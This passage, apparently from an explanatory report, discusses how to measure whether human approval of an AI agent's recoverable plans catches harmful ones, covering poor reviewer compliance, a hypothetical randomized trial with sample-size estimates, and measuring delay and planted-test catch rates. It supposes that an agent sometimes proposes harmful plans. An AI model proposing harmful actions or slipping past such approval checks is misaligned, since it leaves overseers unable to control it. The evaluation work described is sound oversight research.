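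Poor compliance makes a negative result hard to interpret. If hospital staff tick the boxes without pausing, or an agent's user has waived most approval requests, the lack of benefit is weak evidence about what a real check would achieve. The Philadelphia trial avoided this problem because the software enforced the stop, and the stop had a correspondingly large effect on decisions.

### A trial that a company could run

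The example company could produce better evidence itself by randomly assigning each of its 400 recoverable plans a month either to wait for the administrator's approval or to run at once, with the same monitoring in both groups. All plans with a permanent deletion would still need approval.

If 1% of the recoverable plans are harmful and the administrator catches 60% of them, the company would need about 3,000 plans in each group, or 15 months of plans, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in how many harmful plans run. If she catches only 14%, it would need about 74,000 plans in each group, which would take 30 years. This helps explain why direct tests are so rare. Only a company with very many similar plans, or several companies together, could test a weak reviewer this way.

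Delay is much easier to measure, because the company can record it for every plan. Within a few weeks, it would know how much longer approved plans take and how much the wait harms its customers. Combining this with the catch rate from planted tests and the share of damage repaired through monitoring in practice runs would give an estimate within months. The estimate would be less direct than a full trial, but the company could use it to decide which recoverable plans still need approval.
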